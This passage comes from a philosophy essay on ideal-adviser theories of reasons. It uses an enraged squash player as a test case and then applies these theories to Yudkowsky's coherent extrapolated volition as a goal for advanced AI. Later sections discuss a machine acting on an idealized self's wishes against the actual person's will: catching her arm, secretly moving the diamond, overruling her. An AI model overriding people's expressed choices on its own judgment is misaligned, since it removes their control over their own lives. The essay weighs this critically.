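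Tubert would probably answer that this is not the right kind of desire. She discusses a case from Eric Wiland, in which a therapist tells a couple to abstain from sex because he expects this to make them have more of it. She thinks the therapist is manipulating the couple, and that real advice addresses the rational part of a person. If A+ must be able to express her desire in sincere advice, she cannot simply want A to storm off in disgust. But this condition is stricter than Smith's, and Pettit and Smith do not have to accept it. Their version keeps the enraged player's reason to leave and, like Sobel's, gives up the claim that every reason could motivate the person who has it.

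### An adviser in the room

Kate Manne proposed in 2014 that the adviser be a separate person who talks to A. Brunero explains in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* that Manne identified A's reasons with the considerations that A's ideal adviser would be apt to cite in reasoning with A about what to do. The adviser is well informed, as rational as a human being can be, and the person best suited to getting through to A. Manne concluded that A has a reason to do something only if A would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after such a conversation. The motivation would be A's own, and A would not have to become fully rational first, so Manne's proposal looks like a promising way out of Johnson's dilemma.

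Hyun shows that the conditional fallacy comes back, because a conversation can also change a person's reasons. One of his examples is an extreme introvert who gets lonely if she goes too long without company, but is exhausted for weeks by any conversation. She has not spoken to anyone for a long time, and an old friend is in town, so she has a reason to call. After talking to an ideal adviser, however, she would be exhausted and would not want to call her friend at all. Hyun's other example is a proud woman who cannot bear to meet anyone much more rational than herself. No such person exists, so she leads an ordinary life, and when she is hungry she has a reason to eat. If she met her ideal adviser, she would become so depressed that she would lose interest in food.

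Manne had anticipated objections of this kind and suggested considering shorter conversations. By the end of a long talk, Williams's gin drinker knows that his glass contains petrol, so he has no motive to find out what is in it. If the adviser says only that the drink is not what he thinks and that he should find out what it is, he will want to. Hyun accepts this reply for the gin drinker but not for his own two cases, because even the briefest exchange exhausts the introvert, and the proud woman becomes depressed at once.

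A short conversation would also work for most squash players. A friend could say "You're about to hit her, go and get some air", and the player might go, still fuming. In a longer conversation, an adviser who was good at getting through to the player might calm her down, and she would then have no motive to leave. If a single kind word could calm her, even the short conversation would remove her motive to leave, although she had good reason to leave before anyone spoke to her.

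Hyun concludes that Manne had the order of explanation backwards. On his account, reasoning with someone about what she ought to do means helping her recognize something as a reason. The friend on the squash court would then be pointing out a reason the player already had, whether or not the conversation left her wanting to act on it.

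## What the case means for extrapolated volition

Smith and Johnson disagreed about what gives a person a reason to act. Some writers on artificial intelligence have used a similar idealized self to decide what goal to give a machine far more capable than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He called what a person would want under these conditions her extrapolated volition.

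### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who knew this and handed over box A would not be helping Fred, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

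Fred's mistake, like the gin drinker's, concerns one simple fact. Yudkowsky describes another Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but he has made up this justification because he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred subsided, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This Fred is much like Watson's player telling himself that his opponent deserves to be hit.

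Extrapolation can go much further than this. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He explains that in principle this means what would happen if someone put new knowledge into a person's mind, had her think for a year, or waited to see her opinions after fifty years of growing up. The machine would estimate the result without doing any of this to her. Yudkowsky also grades volitions by how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance volition. She would need long education and argument to see the point of a medium-distance one, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible.

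### What "coherent" adds

The machine would extrapolate the volition of everyone now alive, including how they would influence one another, and act where the results strongly agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to weigh how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference of 10% of people might counter a minor and confused preference of 60%. He also wanted the machine to require more agreement to steer people towards something than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

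He soon thought parts of the essay were out of date, and wrote in the published text that it was "already obsolete" after only two days. He had confused the question of how to choose what the machine should do with that of what sort of world people might enjoy living in. He wanted extrapolated volition to be only a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace. Strict rules about agreement might make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace, so he now thought those rules belonged mainly in a description of a pleasant world.

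Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, cautions that a project's first very advanced AI should carry out limited tasks. Extrapolated volition might be a goal for the second, once people can trust themselves to give a machine complicated goals. The page also says the machine should not intervene where people's extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. If they agree about staying alive but differ about pizza toppings, for example, the machine should protect their lives and leave the choice of toppings to them.

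### What A+ wants the machine to do

Yudkowsky's essay treats idealized people both as examples and as advisers. To explain why Fred wants box B, Yudkowsky imagines which box an informed Fred would choose, as in the example model. Elsewhere he imagines future selves warning people that they will regret what they are doing, which is closer to advice. The box case does not settle which model he meant, because an informed Fred would choose box B for himself and would also recommend it to the actual Fred.

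The wording on Arbital is clearer. The machine should do what people would want the machine to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. For one person, leaving coherence aside, this comes to:

Extrapolated volition: the AI should φ ⇔ A+ wants the AI to φ in the evaluated world.

This is close to the advice model, because A+'s desire is about the world A lives in. But the AI acts on the desire, and A may not have to do anything.

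None of these writers mentions the squash player, but the difference between example and advice would matter a great deal to her. A system that could predict A+ perfectly, speaking to her through an earpiece at the end of the match, could give her two different instructions based on the same correct prediction. If it told her to do whatever A+ would do, it would send her across the court to shake hands, and she would probably hit her opponent. If it told her to do what A+ would want her to do, it would send her to the changing room.

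In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) connected Yudkowsky's proposal with the philosophers' ideal advisers. Muehlhauser had already recommended theories of this general kind for machine ethics in a paper with Louie Helm. Like the philosophers, Muehlhauser and Williamson note that a fully informed self has no wish to look up a film's start time, for example, but could still advise the actual person to do so.

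In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky came very close to the advice model. He would give the extrapolated mind an accurate model of the original person, so that it could predict her reactions rather than assume they matched its own. In the squash case, A+ would have to know that A is still furious.

### One judge for every possible life

Muehlhauser and Williamson worried that a machine would have to extrapolate individuals before it could extrapolate humanity, and that this would expose the proposal to old objections. They took four of these from Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), which argues that we cannot equate a person's well-being with what she would prefer if fully informed.

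One objection is that a person's idealized self would give different advice at different times, and it is not clear which advice should count. Another is that people may be unable to judge certain lives without living them. A third is that living one life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An ideal adviser might then have to live every life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that remembering a life would be enough like living it to allow a fair judgement. He also thought the process might drive the adviser mad.

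Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser would still be anyone in particular. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and one of "resolute obtuseness" changes what she can appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might be so changeable that she had no personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. The objection also does not apply to theories in which the adviser knows only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. Van Roojen and Teresa Robertson wanted this sort of modest improvement for other reasons.

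Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine would simulate many versions of the same person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and have them vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life or forget anything. They admit that no member could compare all the lives, and that choosing members at random would be dangerous if most paths led to madness.

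They think a method can still work with such faults, though a definition cannot. A theory of what makes something good for a person has to be right in every case, whereas extrapolation only has to give a machine enough information about what is good for people to produce a world they would like. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern similarly replies to Sobel that his argument seems to require a judge who never errs, and that no way of making moral decisions meets that standard. Gwern also cites Stephen Campbell, who accepts a rough ranking of lives because people manage with rough rankings every day, and Anton Tupa, who thinks an adviser could judge a life from the facts without having lived it.

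This defence answers the complaint that extrapolation would be imprecise, but it assumes that there is something for the machine to find out. David Enoch, in a passage quoted in the comments on Gwern's post, uses the example of a watch. We check its battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If whatever it showed were automatically right, checking would be pointless. Muehlhauser and Williamson can say that improving a person's knowledge is like charging the battery. But Arbital pairs the proposal with a theory on which asking what is right is the same as asking what one's idealized self would want. Someone who holds that theory can accept rough estimates from the machine, but still has to answer Sobel's and Rosati's objections to the theory itself.

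### A life not worth living

Sobel's remaining objection is that A+, having known something close to perfection, might think A so limited that A would be better off dead. A+ might feel about A's life as we would feel about our own after severe brain damage. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that their parliament does not clearly help with this.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that such a judgement may arise because people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so A+ would see A's life as a terrible loss compared with her own. Judging from one's own position also makes preferences inconsistent, and Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation would have to remove that inconsistency anyway. With an accurate model of A, A+ could then recognize that a modest improvement would delight A. Another commenter thought A+ would more naturally want the machine to raise A to A+'s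 level.

Yudkowsky's reply succeeds if A+'s low opinion of A's life comes only from comparing it with her own. It is weaker if A+ has come to think that the things A enjoys, such as squash, are not worth enjoying. She would learn from an accurate model how much pleasure A takes in them, but she might not think the pleasure counted for much.

The parliament has since run into a different problem. Its members need to know what happens if they cannot agree, and in Bostrom's original version one of them, chosen at random, becomes dictator. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing the danger in this. Suppose that 99% of members would give everyone an outcome worth +1, while 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the majority, a random dictator is then worth

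0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Everyone else would do better to give the 1% every resource in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He added that his own proposal "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", meaning humans at their present intelligence.

### Her temper and her crossword

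Even with a single, sane and sympathetic A+, the squash player's case leaves some difficult choices, including which of A's desires should influence what A+ wants. Yudkowsky's essay says that before counting one of Fred's desires, the machine should ask whether Fred would want it to count. The player would presumably want her urge to hit left out, while Tubert's Irina may be happy for her craving for pickles to count. This rule does better than Tubert's, which could not distinguish the two desires.

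But Yudkowsky's rule leaves open which of A's traits the machine should treat as fixed. Smith's A+ had to accept A's temper because A could not change it on the spot. A machine might be able to calm her in seconds with a drug or a few well-chosen words, and A+ might then want it to do that so she could shake hands. For a player who has always wished she were calmer, this would fit Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wished we were. Another player might want to learn to control her temper herself and would feel cheated if a machine did it for her.

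Extrapolation can make a wish of this kind disappear. Someone doing a crossword (A) wants to work out the answers, but her fully informed self (A+) already knows them all and has nothing to work out. A machine that copied A+'s wishes would have no reason to leave the puzzle alone, whereas one that followed what A+ wanted for A could let her finish it. Yudkowsky leaves room for this, since one of the ways he lists of helping Fred is to let him choose the wrong box so that he learns to be careful. He also wrote that humanity needed a system that would "shut up and help", and he thought that people should work out their own philosophies without asking their extrapolated volitions for the answers.

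Under the advice model, the crossword remains worth doing only if A+ still sees the point of it. Railton admitted that A+ might be unable to set her own desires aside, and someone who has long known every answer may think puzzles are a waste of time.

### When the machine can catch her arm

Smith's A+ wants A to leave the court because only A can act, and she would probably swing. A machine with a body could stand between the players or catch A's arm. If it caught her arm every time, the earlier sum would no longer include the harm of a blow, and walking over might be better than leaving, even though A lacks self-control.

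The machine would still need to know which kind of help A+ wanted. If it seized the player's arm in front of a crowd, she might wish it had simply told her to go. Similarly, a helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. Fred gets his diamond each way, but he might reasonably object to the secrecy. A+'s desire that A should shake hands therefore does not show that she wants the machine to bring the handshake about by any available means.

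Yudkowsky preferred preventing to steering, which would favour stopping the blow over arranging the handshake. He also hoped that extrapolated humanity would choose a few rules that people could understand, rather than have the machine manage every detail of their lives. Such a machine might never interfere in a squash match. If it did, it would also have to consider the wishes of the opponent, who presumably does not want to be hit, regardless of what A's idealized self wants.

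### Help she would refuse

Johnson objected that A+ wanting A to leave the court does not imply that anyone has a motive to leave. This objection matters much less for a machine's goal than for a theory of reasons, though neither Johnson nor Yudkowsky makes the comparison. If designers succeed in making a machine do what A+ wants, the machine's goal supplies the motive, and the machine can lead the player off the court even if she is too enraged to understand why she should go. Someone could therefore agree with Johnson that the advice model fails as an account of reasons and still want an AI to use it.

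The gap that Johnson noticed appears again when A objects to what the machine does for her. Rosati argued that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that she may not care what her ideal adviser wants. In Norlin's example, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) replies to Rosati's related worry that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and ignore her ideals. It proposes counting her ideals among her motives. Yudkowsky similarly includes people's wishes to be better than they are. This helps with a player who is ashamed of her temper, but not with a person whose extrapolated wishes would make no sense to her.

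Yudkowsky held that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky did not apply the same limit to a very powerful machine. He thought a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it because he insisted would be little better than a murderer. Yet he also denied that the extrapolated volition of humankind would have any moral authority, and he felt no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. Under his proposal, a machine might therefore overrule someone who has no obligation to agree with it.

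It would be better to ask the squash player before the match what she wants the machine to do if she loses her temper than to ask afterwards whether she approves of what it did. On the morning of the match she is calm, and the machine has done nothing to her. Using her later approval as the test invites the conditional fallacy again, because what the machine does to her can affect whether she approves. An hour after the match she would probably be glad that something had kept her away from her opponent. But she might be just as grateful if the machine had permanently altered her temperament, and her gratitude would be poor evidence that she had wanted the change.
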